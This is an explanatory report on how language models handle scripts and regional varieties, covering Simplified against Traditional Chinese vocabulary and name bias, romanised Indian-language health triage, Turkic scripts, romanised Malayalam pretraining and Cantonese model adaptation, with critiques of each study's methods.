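Languages other than English make up about 29 per cent of MrBERT's training data, ten points less than in Apertus. These shares do not follow population, since Basque, with under a million speakers, has slightly more text than Norwegian. MrBERT covers one-fiftieth as many languages as Apertus, but its smaller languages get hardly more text. Irish has about 640 million tokens in MrBERT, close to the estimate for Swahili in Apertus. Dropping 1,700 tiny languages frees almost no room because they make up so little of the data at their natural frequency.

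## Simplified against Traditional Chinese: one test on eleven models

FineWeb2 puts all Mandarin text under one label, and ATLAS scores Chinese only in Simplified script, so neither shows how well a model serves people who write in Traditional characters. *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu et al., 2025) tested this by asking eleven models the same questions in both scripts, using a benchmark called SC-TC-Bench. Most models answered Traditional questions with mainland vocabulary far more often than they answered Simplified questions with Taiwanese vocabulary. But most preferred Taiwanese names when picking an employee from a list.

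The experiments ran from October 2024 to May 2025. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1, three mainland Chinese models from 2023 or earlier (Qwen-1.5, ChatGLM-2 and Baichuan-2), and the Taiwanese models Breeze and Taiwan-LLM.

### A word for each definition

In the first task, a model reads a definition and must name the thing it defines in one word. The definitions cover 110 things, from level crossings to broccoli, that have one name in mainland China and another in Taiwan. Lyu and colleagues took the word pairs from a 2014 book of cross-strait vocabulary. They asked for each word 15 times in Simplified and 15 times in Traditional characters.

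Pineapple is 菠萝 on the mainland and 鳳梨 in Taiwan. If the question is in Traditional characters, there are three possible results:

- **Correct:** the model answers 鳳梨, the Taiwanese word.
- **Misaligned:** the model answers with the mainland word, even if it writes it in Traditional characters as 菠蘿.
- **Incorrect:** the model answers anything else, such as "papaya", which is what Qwen-1.5 said.

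For a question in Simplified characters, the mainland word is correct and the Taiwanese word is misaligned. A misaligned answer shows that the model identified the item but used the other region's name for it, as happens when software converts characters without changing the words.

Every model except Breeze was correct significantly more often in Simplified than in Traditional, and all eleven gave the other region's word more often in Traditional. Lyu and colleagues count a term as misaligned for a model if the model gave the other region's word in at least three of the 15 trials. On average, the models had 37.5 misaligned terms out of 110 in Traditional and 4.4 in Simplified. In Traditional, DeepSeek-R1 had 72, the most of any model Lyu and colleagues single out, and Breeze had only 16.

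The full results make Taiwanese training look less successful than Breeze's low count alone does. Lyu and colleagues list the outcome of every trial, and the table totals them for five models asked in Traditional characters. The last column counts only the answers in which the model gave one of the two regional words.

| Model | Correct | Misaligned | Incorrect | Taiwanese word, when the model gave either word |
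|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 44% | 35% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 52% | 27% | 29% |
| Breeze | 21% | 15% | 64% | 59% |
| Qwen-1.5 | 13% | 37% | 50% | 26% |
| Taiwan-LLM | 8% | 27% | 65% | 24% |

Breeze was correct no more often than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. It gave fewer mainland words mainly because it gave neither word in nearly two thirds of the trials. When it gave one of the two, it usually gave the Taiwanese word, unlike the other four models. Taiwan-LLM, which was built for Taiwan, favored the mainland word as strongly as Qwen-1.5 did.

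Pineapple is an unrepresentative example. Nine of the eleven models produced neither word in any of their 15 Traditional trials, Baichuan-2 always produced 菠蘿, and DeepSeek-R1 produced each word twice.

### How far to trust the scores

Lyu and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, sort a sample of the incorrect answers. It judged that 54 per cent of GPT-4o's incorrect Traditional Chinese answers used a less common word for the right thing. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels only 72 per cent of the time, so the 54 per cent figure is rough.

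Some answers counted as misaligned are also common in Taiwan. The expected Taiwanese word for a fine is 罰鍰, the legal term for an administrative penalty, but people in Taiwan commonly say 罰款, which eight of the models gave every time. For bicycle, 自行車 is ordinary Taiwanese usage alongside the expected 腳踏車. Three Taiwanese reviewers checked whether the Taiwanese words were in common use, but not whether the mainland words were too. The true misalignment rate is therefore probably lower than the published one, though this is unlikely to explain the gap between 37.5 terms and 4.4.

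The Traditional questions may also have pushed models towards mainland answers. Many definitions came from the mainland-published vocabulary book or a Simplified dictionary, and Lyu and colleagues used software to convert them to Traditional. One sign of the conversion is that the main Traditional prompt uses 爲, which Taiwan's standard writes as 為. The Taiwanese reviewers accepted the converted text, and two rewordings of the prompt gave almost the same results. But Lyu and colleagues did not test definitions written from scratch by a Taiwanese writer.

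Lyu and colleagues chose 15 trials using a standard calculation that assumes independent answers. By that calculation, they needed about 1,568 answers per script to detect a difference of five percentage points. But most models gave the same answer to a question nearly every time, so the effective sample is closer to 110 terms than to 1,650 answers. The large gaps remain convincing with this smaller sample, but small ones may not.

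### Counting the words in nine corpora

Lyu and colleagues attribute the misaligned answers mainly to an imbalance in training text. Because the models' developers do not publish their full training data, they counted how many documents in nine public corpora contained each word. They then compared two groups of terms, those that at least half of the models had misaligned and the rest. In the table, a ratio of 2 means the mainland word appears in twice as many documents as the Taiwanese one.

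| Corpus | Ratio for misaligned terms | Ratio for other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia in Taiwanese Chinese | 1.34 | 0.15 |
| Common Crawl, Traditional Chinese | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| C4, Traditional Chinese | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| OpenOrca instructions, Traditional Chinese version | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| TaiwanChat conversations | 5.46 | 0.07 |
| C4, both scripts | 5.05 | 1.02 |

In each of the five Traditional corpora, the mainland word is relatively more common for the terms that models got wrong, and in three of them it outnumbers the Taiwanese word. Training data drawn only from these three corpora would therefore still contain more mainland words than Taiwanese ones for those terms.

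In the two Traditional web corpora, Taiwanese words are three to eight times as common as mainland ones, even for the misaligned terms. The mainland words are more common in Wikipedia, which people from several regions write together, and in two collections of sample instructions and conversations. One of these collections, TaiwanChat, comes from a developer of Taiwan-LLM. GPT-3.5 wrote much of the Chinese used to finetune Taiwan-LLM, and mainland words in that text may explain why the model was so weak on Taiwanese vocabulary. However, the TaiwanChat counts are small, with the mainland word for each misaligned term appearing in about eight documents on average and the Taiwanese word in between one and two.

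The mixed version of C4 is the closest of the nine to a general model's training data, and it has the clearest pattern. For misaligned terms, the mainland word is five times as common as the Taiwanese word, while the two are about equally common for the rest.

The three Simplified corpora fit the explanation less well. Mainland words dominate in both groups of terms, and in two of the three corpora their dominance is stronger for the terms that models did not misalign. The pattern therefore holds in seven of the nine corpora, although Lyu and colleagues claim it is consistent across all nine. The evidence is also only correlational. Confirming the cause would require training two models on the same text, with extra documents containing the Taiwanese words added for one of them.

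### Ten mainland names and ten Taiwanese names

In the second task, a model receives a list of 20 employees described as having similar abilities and must choose one based only on the name. Ten names are common in mainland China and written in Simplified characters, and ten are common in Taiwan and written in Traditional characters. Lyu and colleagues shuffled the order of the names and gave each model 18,000 lists in each of three languages: English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese.

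Most models chose Taiwanese names more often than mainland ones. The exceptions were ChatGLM-2, which chose mainland names more often in all three languages, and Taiwan-LLM, which did so in English and Simplified Chinese. With Simplified prompts, Breeze failed to choose a valid name 81 per cent of the time, usually responding that it lacked information, while GPT-4o failed 2 per cent of the time.

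The preference for Taiwanese names is the opposite of what the vocabulary test would suggest. Lyu and colleagues tested four possible explanations for it.

The preference remained when the researchers matched names by how common each was in its own region. They also counted how often each name appeared in a web corpus, in case models favoured celebrities. For most models, the counts were not significantly related to the choices. Baichuan-2 picked 王俊凱, a celebrity's name, in 0.11 per cent of trials, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

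**Gender.** The mainland names were 134 female and 18 male, while the Taiwanese names were evenly split. Almost all the models preferred men, so this imbalance could have favoured the Taiwanese names. When a list had the same number of men from each region, models still chose the Taiwanese name in 66 per cent of 48,795 valid choices. A further run with five men and five women from each region reduced the preference for Taiwanese names but did not remove it in most models.

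Lyu and colleagues prompted seven models with a given name and measured the probability that each assigned to different surnames. They then checked how often each model, choosing between two people, picked the one with the more probable surname. The rate ranged from 58 per cent for Breeze to 98 per cent for the larger Llama 3. Five of the seven models also assigned higher probabilities to the Taiwanese surnames. Given names may affect the choice too. Baichuan-2 and Qwen-1.5 sometimes explained their choices without being asked, and used words such as "talented" more often for Taiwanese names. The character 俊, which suggests talent, is common in the Taiwanese names and absent from the mainland ones.

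Three names occur in both regions and differ only in script. When the list contained only these three, each in both scripts, most models switched to preferring the Simplified version.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that characters and script each explain part of the preference. The evidence for characters is reasonable, but the script result contradicts their conclusion. Models preferred the Simplified form when the name was the same, so script cannot explain their preference for Taiwanese names in the full lists. Something about the names themselves must outweigh the effect of script. The script test also used only three names, all women's.

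The study did not test a fifth explanation, that the names suggest different ages. Many names on the mainland list, such as 秀英 and 建国, are typical of people born in the middle of the twentieth century, whereas 冠宇 and 承翰 on the Taiwanese list suggest someone much younger. A model that associates employability with youth would choose the Taiwanese names even if it had no preference for Taiwan. Matching the names by typical decade of birth would show whether age explains the result.

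### What tokenisation can explain

Lyu and colleagues suggest that tokenisation contributes to the bias because models split the two scripts into different numbers of tokens. Most large models use a tokeniser that starts from the bytes of a text and merges common sequences of them. Before any merging, Simplified and Traditional characters both take three bytes each, a starting length that Kim and Jung (2026) call the encoding floor in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*. Merging creates the difference, because a common Simplified character becomes a single token while a rarer Traditional one may remain as two or three.

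The table gives the average number of tokens in a three-character name. Lyu and colleagues counted the tokens in each name in its original script, then again after converting it to the other script.

| Model | Mainland names, Simplified | Mainland names, converted to Traditional | Taiwanese names, Traditional | Taiwanese names, converted to Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 5.47 | 6.15 | 5.89 | 5.61 |
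| GPT-4o | 3.06 | 3.54 | 4.04 | 3.35 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 2.88 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 2.96 |
| Breeze | 5.14 | 4.93 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| Taiwan-LLM | 7.08 | 6.91 | 7.74 | 7.72 |

GPT-4o uses 21 per cent more tokens for a Taiwanese name in Traditional characters than for the same name in Simplified. Breeze, whose developers adapted it for Traditional Chinese, uses fewer tokens for the Traditional version. A higher token count raises the cost of each message and may make rare characters harder to learn, since the model has to assemble them from fragments.

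These token counts depend more on the tokenizer than on the language. In *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026), GPT-4's tokenizer needs 15 per cent more tokens for Chinese text than for English text with the same content, while the tokenizer of GLM, a Chinese model, needs about 8 per cent fewer. A larger vocabulary also reduces the count, because it has room for rarer characters. Kim and Jung designed an encoding that starts each Chinese character at two tokens instead of three. It reduced the inequality in token counts between languages by 12 per cent with a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens, but by only 2 per cent with 256,000.

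Tokenisation cannot explain the vocabulary results. A writer using Traditional characters could call a computer mouse either 滑鼠 or 鼠標, and the tokeniser can represent both. Which word a model uses depends on what it learned about when people use each one.

Token count is also a weak explanation for the name results. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have identical token counts but made very different choices. With Simplified prompts and lists matched for popularity and gender, GPT-3.5 chose mainland names in 74 to 87 per cent of its valid answers and GPT-4 in 24 to 49 per cent. GPT-4o preferred Taiwanese names even though they take more tokens in that model. At most, a lower token count might help explain why models preferred the Simplified form of the same name. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the causes are hard to separate, because how often a character appears in the training text affects both how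 the tokenizer splits it and how readily the model produces it.

### What an unbiased answer would be

Lyu and colleagues consider two standards for the name task. A model that chose each region's names half the time would show no regional bias, but declining to choose is better, since a name is no evidence of ability. Refusals can also hide a preference, so a low rate of valid answers is good behaviour but doesn't prove that the model is neutral.

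For vocabulary, Lyu and colleagues treat a model as unbiased if its rates of correct and misaligned answers are the same in both scripts. A model can have equal rates of correct answers by doing badly in both, and Breeze came close to this. The standard also assumes that anyone writing in Traditional characters wants Taiwanese words. People in Hong Kong write 菠蘿 for pineapple and 地鐵 for the underground, both of which SC-TC-Bench counts as misaligned. Lyu and colleagues left Hong Kong and Macau to future work. When a question's script is the only clue, the best answer might be to give both words, but the models were told to answer with one.

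One-word answers also leave out most of what people use models for. A model that answers 滑鼠 when given a definition may still use mainland vocabulary in a long report, or it may do better there because earlier sentences show which variety the user writes. SC-TC-Bench cannot distinguish these cases.

### Understanding regional expressions

Tests from 2026 cover newer models and more regions, but most test models' comprehension of Taiwanese text rather than their word choice. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions from five places. In one Taiwanese question, a friend calls someone 假仙, meaning that she puts on an act, and the model has to pick the replies that fit this meaning. An answer counts as correct only if the model selects every right option and no wrong one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

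| Region | Average of 11 models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9 | 81.9 | 77.6 | 83.4 |
| Mainland China | 58.1 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 85.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 81.5 |
| Singapore | 31.5 | 42.7 | 57.7 | 79.5 |

Taiwan had the highest average, and DeepSeek-V3.1 came within two points of the human score there. Different people wrote the questions for each region, so the sets may not be equally hard for a model, although the human scores are fairly close. Some weak models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lower the average in every region.

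These results do not contradict SC-TC-Bench. A model can understand 鳳梨 if the word appeared often enough in its training data, but still write 菠蘿 because that word appeared more often.

Hong Kong and Taiwan both use Traditional characters, but for very different varieties of Chinese. SEA-LION, a 27-billion-parameter model aimed at Southeast Asia, scored 74.2 per cent on the Taiwanese questions and 8.5 per cent on those from Hong Kong, which are largely in written Cantonese. When Zheng and colleagues converted the questions to Simplified characters, scores fell substantially for Hong Kong and rose slightly for Taiwan, so the script itself was no obstacle to understanding Taiwanese expressions. They suggest that Hong Kong's characters, vocabulary and grammar work together as clues, and that conversion removes some of them.

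A simple prompt closed a little of the gap. When Zheng and colleagues told five models to answer as a regional expert, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points for Taiwan and 3.9 for Hong Kong. The models evidently had some of the knowledge but did not use it by default.

### Exam knowledge and everyday knowledge

The broadest test of knowledge about Taiwan, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 108 models. One set of questions comes from 15 years of national examinations, and another is about everyday life in Taiwan, such as the rules about drinking water on the metro. A model drafted the everyday questions from a community-written collection of articles, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of seven models had answered wrongly in August 2026.

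| Model | Examinations | Everyday Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Best Gemini score | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mistral-Large, 675 billion parameters | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 3 finetuned for Taiwan, 4 billion | 46.5% | 46.2% |
| TAIDE's Llama 3.1 model, 8 billion | 16.5% | 38.8% |

Google's Gemini models took the first three places on both sets. The strongest models can answer many questions about Taiwan correctly, including some on topics that examinations don't cover, even though their developers train them for worldwide use. The small Taiwanese version of Gemma 3 matched a model 17 times its size on everyday knowledge but trailed it by 20 points on examinations. Extra training on local text seems to help most with facts that rarely appear elsewhere. The two lead authors belong to Twinkle AI, the community that made the small model, but they have published the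 questions, so others can repeat the comparison.

The score for TAIDE, the government's model, is mostly a result of formatting. Huang and colleagues required models to put the answer in a marked box, and TAIDE did so in only 32 per cent of its examination answers. When a program instead searched the whole response for the chosen letter, TAIDE's score rose from 16.5 to 47.9 per cent. Formatting also affected Mistral-Large. An early prompt used 甲, a traditional label for a first option, as an example, and the model copied that style instead of answering A, B, C or D. It scored 58.2 per cent with that prompt and 83.9 per cent with a corrected one. Differences of a few points between models on Chinese benchmarks therefore mean little unless every model has followed the answer format.

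Both sets are multiple-choice, so a model never has to write a Taiwanese word. In separate trials with written answers, Huang and colleagues found errors that multiple-choice questions would miss. Taiwan counts 1912 as year 1, so its year 115 is 2026, but Llama 3.3 converted it to 2027. The model also invented a character when writing 左營, the name of a district and railway station in Kaohsiung.

Two other tests measure models' output. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* reports that models' answers about Taiwan still depended on the script of the question after researchers had removed the models' tendency to refuse. *VisTW* (2026) tests models that read both images and text, and counts the Simplified characters in their replies to Taiwanese users. The rate ranged from 3 to 19 per cent. After the researchers deducted points for these characters, Gemini-3-Pro led Qwen3 235B, the strongest model with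 downloadable weights, by up to 22 points on dialogue. The deduction applies to characters, not vocabulary, so a reply that used 鼠標, the mainland word for a computer mouse, in Traditional characters would lose no points.

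## Indian languages written in Latin letters: a health triage test

Books, news sites and official documents in Hindi, Telugu and other Indian languages use each language's native script, such as Devanagari for Hindi. Many speakers, however, often type messages in Latin letters, a practice called romanisation. For example, the Hindi for "How are you?" is आप कैसे हैं in Devanagari and *aap kaise hain* in Latin letters, with the same words and grammar.

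*Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study of social media posts that mixed Hindi and English, in which native Hindi speakers wrote 93 per cent of their posts in Latin letters and 3 per cent in Devanagari. Romanised text has no fixed spelling. In messages to one Indian health service, the word for a vaccination appears as both *tika* and *teka*, and the word for "when" as both *kab* and *kb*. No large, well-organised corpus records the spellings people use, so models learn these languages mostly from formal text, which looks quite different from the romanised text they then have to process.

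### Sorting messages by urgency

In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) measured how much romanised text worsens language models' triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They worked with an unnamed non-profit maternal health organisation in India, whose medical staff answer WhatsApp questions from pregnant women, mothers and carers. From about 133,000 conversations, they drew 3,156 messages: 1,791 in romanised Indian languages or Nepali, 1,042 in native scripts, and 323 in English for comparison.

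Each model had to label a message as an emergency, a non-emergency or lacking sufficient information, and explain the choice in a sentence or two. The prompt included triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms. The nine models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-80B, DeepSeek-V3, three smaller open models and Sarvam, which specialises in Indian languages. The researchers scored them with F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels and reaches 100 when every label is correct.

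Every model did worse on romanised messages than on native-script or English ones, usually by 5 to 12 points. GPT-4o scored 81.3 on native script and 75.3 on romanised text, and Llama 4 scored 77.6 and 73.0. The table averages the published scores of the five strongest models for each language.

| Language | Native-script messages | Romanised messages | F1, native | F1, romanised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
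| Hindi | 145 | 717 | 80.4 | 76.6 | 3.8 |
| Punjabi | 128 | 227 | 82.5 | 70.9 | 11.6 |
| Telugu | 140 | 383 | 79.6 | 65.5 | 14.1 |
| Nepali | 125 | 87 | 75.7 | 61.4 | 14.3 |
| Kannada | 252 | 211 | 79.8 | 63.0 | 16.8 |
| Marathi | 252 | 166 | 76.8 | 59.8 | 17.1 |

Hindi had the smallest gap and supplied 40 per cent of the romanised messages, so the overall figures understate the problem for speakers of the other five languages. The five models averaged 79.6 on English messages, so Latin letters were not an obstacle in themselves.

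The researchers estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the organisation's scale. They multiply the 41 million people its programmes have reached by the 56 per cent of sampled messages that were romanised and by an average gap of 8.5 points, which gives 1.95 million. This assumes that each person reached since 2014 sent one message, although the programmes do much more than answer WhatsApp messages, and it treats a gap in F1 as a difference in error rate. The same calculation for the 133,000 conversations in the study gives about 6,300 extra errors.

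The reference labels are another weakness. For most messages, three of the strongest models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-80B, chose the label by majority vote after reading both the message and the medical staff's reply. On 300 messages labelled by people with clinical training, this panel agreed well with them overall, with an F1 of 89.8, but it recognised only 47 per cent of the messages that should have been labelled "insufficient information". The tested models were marked wrong for choosing that label on 20 per cent of romanised messages and 11 per cent of native-script ones, and some of those choices may have been right. A revised version of the study rescored two models and still found a gap between scripts, averaging about 6 points for GPT-4o and 12 for Qwen3-80B across the six languages.

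### Understood but misclassified

The study's central finding is that models often worked out what a romanised message meant but still gave it the wrong label. One person wrote *Tika kb lgega isko*, "When will this one get the vaccine". Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated it correctly in its explanation, then labelled it as having insufficient information because it mentioned no symptoms. The same model called a similar vaccination question in Devanagari routine and labelled it non-emergency. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of research on script conversion, describes experiments that fit this pattern, in which models represented a concept the same way internally whether the input was in native script or Latin letters.

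A model's written explanation of its answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer, so the revised study includes a more controlled comparison. It used pairs of health questions with the same content, one in native script and one in Latin letters. A language model judged from the explanations whether the triage model had understood each question, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the judge found that it had understood both. Human checkers agreed with the judge in 86 per cent of a small sample.

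| Language | Pairs kept | F1, native | F1, romanised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 364 | 76.5 | 74.5 | −2.0 |
| Punjabi | 324 | 72.3 | 73.1 | +0.8 |
| Telugu | 174 | 73.7 | 72.7 | −1.0 |
| Nepali | 257 | 75.7 | 71.0 | −4.7 |
| Marathi | 263 | 72.6 | 63.7 | −8.9 |
| Kannada | 145 | 79.1 | 67.9 | −11.2 |

The central finding therefore holds for Kannada and Marathi and, less clearly, for Nepali. In the other three languages, models classified both versions about equally well when they understood both. If every language started with 397 questions, as English did, the models understood both versions of 92 per cent of the Hindi questions but only 44 per cent of the Telugu and 37 per cent of the Kannada questions. For Telugu, the problem seems to be mostly comprehension, and for Kannada it is both comprehension and judgement.

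Khullar and colleagues suggest that irregular spelling makes the models less certain, which pushes borderline messages into the wrong category. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, entropy averaged 3.6 bits per token for native script, 4.9 for English and 5.6 for romanised text. The native-script figure is probably misleadingly low, since it is below the figure for English, the language such models know best. A tokenizer often splits one native character into several tokens, and the later ones are easy to guess from the first. Romanised text was only slightly harder to predict than English.

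The five strongest models averaged 80.3 on romanised messages that contained English words and 70.4 on those that didn't. A word such as "baby" or "month" has a familiar spelling and may help a model interpret the rest of the message.

### Converting the message first

If spelling is the obstacle, converting each romanised message to its native script before classifying it should help. The researchers had GPT-4o transliterate the messages, then ran the triage on the transliterated text.

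| Text the model classified | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Romanised message as sent | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| Romanised message translated into English | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| Romanised message transliterated into native script | 80.1 | 76.4 |
| Messages sent in native script | 81.3 | 77.6 |

Transliteration closed about four fifths of the gap for GPT-4o and three quarters for Llama 4, but required an extra model call for each message. Translation into English helped less, perhaps because it changes more of the content.

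These results count against the view that more text alone would close the gap. GPT-4o recovered most of the loss between the first row and the third without further training, so its existing training must already have covered romanised spelling well enough. Prompting it directly for a label did not make full use of that training. More romanised text in pretraining might make the extra step unnecessary, and might well help with the Telugu and Kannada messages that models could not interpret, but developers can use the extra step now.

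In the revised study, the researchers tested a cheaper version of the same idea, a prompt adapted to the script of the message. With this prompt on every message, GPT-4o caught fewer romanised emergencies in five of the six languages. In Punjabi, the share fell from 67 to 52 per cent. The researchers then applied the prompt only to the 24 per cent of messages the model was uncertain about. F1 on romanised messages rose by an average of 7.5 points, and the share of emergencies caught rose in every language. But GPT-4o still missed between 24 and 38 per cent of romanised emergencies, depending on the language, too many for a service to rely on it unsupervised.

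Some developers romanise text on purpose. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) describes RomanSetu, a method that gives romanised text to models trained mainly on English. Romanised text needs a quarter to a half as many tokens as native script, and results match on a range of tasks.

### Languages with two established scripts

Romanised Hindi is informal, so models' low scores on it could come from slang and typing errors as well as from the script. Languages with two standard scripts allow a cleaner comparison because software can convert a carefully edited question from one script to the other with very few errors.

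Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues (2025), in *TUMLU*, did this with school-level exam questions in four Turkic languages. The table shows two models' scores alongside the number of words in each script in FineWeb2, a rough guide to how much text was available.

| Language | Script | Words in FineWeb2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimean Tatar | Latin | 21 million | 80.0% | 61.8% |
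| | Cyrillic | 2 million | 66.1% | 47.6% |
| Kazakh | Cyrillic | 1,837 million | 82.7% | 64.3% |
| | Latin | 0 | 78.0% | 54.1% |
| Uyghur | Arabic | not listed | 70.8% | 56.1% |
| | Latin | not listed | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| Uzbek | Latin | 617 million | 68.6% | 50.4% |
| | Cyrillic | 492 million | 67.9% | 51.1% |

In Crimean Tatar, Kazakh and Uyghur, models generally scored higher in the script with more text. For Uyghur, that is Arabic script, which people use almost exclusively. The one exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 28 per cent on the Uyghur questions in Arabic script and 41 per cent in Latin. In Uzbek, where the two scripts have similar amounts of text, the differences are small enough to be chance.

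However, the size of the gap does not follow the amount of text. Claude lost less than five points on Latin-script Kazakh, which has no text in FineWeb2, but 14 on Cyrillic Crimean Tatar, which has some. Related languages may explain this. Isbarov and colleagues found that models answering in Crimean Tatar mostly wrote a blend of it and Turkish, which uses Latin letters and has far more text. Models can probably draw on that Turkish more easily when a Crimean Tatar question is in Latin letters than when it is in Cyrillic. This would agree with the ATLAS finding that training on one language helps more with another when they share a script.

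Punjabi shows that models don't always work best in a language's most widely used script. About 50 million people in India use the Gurmukhi script, and about 60 million in Pakistan use Shahmukhi, a form of the Arabic script. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) tested ten models that read both images and text on the same 375 picture questions in Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and Latin letters. Eight of the ten did best in Gurmukhi, and scores in Shahmukhi averaged 7.7 points lower. GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly in Gurmukhi but only 78 per cent correctly in all three scripts, so it got about one question in eight right in Gurmukhi but wrong in at least one other script. The team attributes the result to Gurmukhi's greater presence in Indian web corpora, but did not count the text in either script.

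### Training on romanised text

The supply explanation can be tested more directly by adding text in one script and seeing which scores change. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, reports such an experiment in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The researchers continued pretraining an NVIDIA model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them Malayalam, and varied the kind of Malayalam text. They tested the results on romanised Malayalam versions of MILU, a set of Indian exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

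| Malayalam text in training | Exam questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| None added (starting model) | 44.3% | 19.6% |
| Web text | 45.7% | 21.9% |
| Web text and translated text in native script | 47.0% | 30.1% |
| Web text and translated text in Latin letters | 64.4% | 73.1% |

Training on translated text in native script raised the exam score on native-script questions from 59.7 to 64.0 per cent, but hardly any of that gain carried over to romanised questions. Training on romanised text brought the score on romanised questions up to about the same level, 64.4 per cent. In a separate run covering twelve languages, replacing a ninth of the Indian-language text with romanised text changed no native-script average by more than 0.6 points.

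The training mixes also differed in other ways, and each result comes from a single run, but neither is likely to explain a gain as large as 43 points in mathematics. More text helped here when it was in the form the test used. GPT-4o could already process much of the romanised text in the triage study, so it had less to gain from such training than NVIDIA's starting model, which could barely use romanised Malayalam.

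The gain may not be the same size on real messages. A language model produced the romanised training text by transliterating translated documents, and its spelling is probably more regular than the spelling in a worried parent's message. The experiment included no messages that people had typed themselves.

### Replying in Latin letters

A health service or chatbot also has to answer in the language and script its users read. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, asked four newer models to rewrite 142 English questions and answers in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash used native script in 17 per cent of its Telugu answers. Qwen3.5-35B returned the English text unchanged in 11 per cent of Telugu and 13 per cent of Kannada answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely made either mistake.

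Native speakers then gave 72 of the answers scores out of 12. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.3, mainly because GPT-5.5's wording was more natural. Each language had only one rater, and the sample deliberately included known failures, so the ratings do not describe typical answers. Sharma and colleagues' main score was an automatic measure that compares an answer's meaning with that of the English original. It put the two models only 0.004 apart on a scale that ends at 1. It also gave Qwen's unchanged English answers a perfect 1.0, while the model's answers that were actually in romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. Using this measure to choose training text or compare models would reward answers that ignored the request.

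## Adapting existing models to Cantonese, Chichewa and Māori

NVIDIA's developers had 45 billion tokens of Malayalam to train on, but two projects from 2026 had less than a billion tokens per language. CantoneseLLM v2, by Cheng and colleagues, adapts Alibaba's Qwen3 models to the Cantonese of Hong Kong. A Microsoft research lab tried its procedure, BYOL (Bring Your Own Language), on Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand. The Chichewa and Māori models answered many more test questions correctly than the models they started from. The finished Cantonese models scored lower than Alibaba's own chat models, but they learned to reason and answer in Cantonese.

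### A large spoken language with little writing

About 85 million people speak Cantonese, mostly in Hong Kong, Macau and southern China. Speakers of Cantonese and Mandarin cannot understand each other. But when Hong Kong people write a news article or a contract, they normally use written Chinese, whose grammar and vocabulary follow Mandarin. "Now", for example, is 而家 in Cantonese and 現在 in written Chinese. Many people long dismissed writing that follows Cantonese speech as vulgar, so it appears mainly in messages, forums and other informal places.

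Jiang, Truong and colleagues (2025) give further reasons for the scarcity of Cantonese text in *Developing and Utilizing a Large-Scale Cantonese Dataset for Multi-Tasking*. Cantonese speakers overseas tend to write in English. Many colloquial expressions have no standard written form, and writers mix in English words, both of which make the text harder to collect and clean.

### From thirteen years of crawls to 31,505 documents

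Cheng and colleagues started with all 111 Common Crawl snapshots up to September 2025. They kept Chinese pages in which no more than 1 per cent of the characters were Simplified, then removed repetitive pages, repeated lines and near-duplicates. They used a detector to pick out the Cantonese pages and deduplicated once more across all the years, which left 477,298 documents, or about one for every hundred in the rebuilt FineWeb-zhtw. The count excludes Wikipedia and LIHKG, a popular Hong Kong forum, because the team could get both more reliably elsewhere. It also excludes Cantonese written in Simplified characters, as some people in mainland China write it.

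A small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then rated each document's educational quality from 1 to 5 and estimated how quickly it would go out of date. The team kept every document rated 5, those rated 4 if their content would last, and those rated 3 if their content would last and suited readers more advanced than the general public. Of the documents rated, 31,505, or 6.6 per cent, passed. These rules favour textbook-like writing, and most written Cantonese is casual, so they probably removed much of the everyday language a chatbot needs.

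For written Chinese, eight snapshots from 2025 were enough. The team selected 2.5 million documents using 345 keywords related to Hong Kong and to school and academic subjects, but many more of these documents centred on Taiwan than on Hong Kong. The team therefore kept only text about Hong Kong or about no particular region, and 141,230 documents remained after further quality checks.

| Source | Tokens | Share |
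|---|---|---|
| Web pages in written Chinese | 215 million | 27.5% |
| English text | 164 million | 20.9% |
| Web fiction and creative writing | 134 million | 17.1% |
| Encyclopaedias | 98 million | 12.5% |
| News and generated commentary | 66 million | 8.4% |
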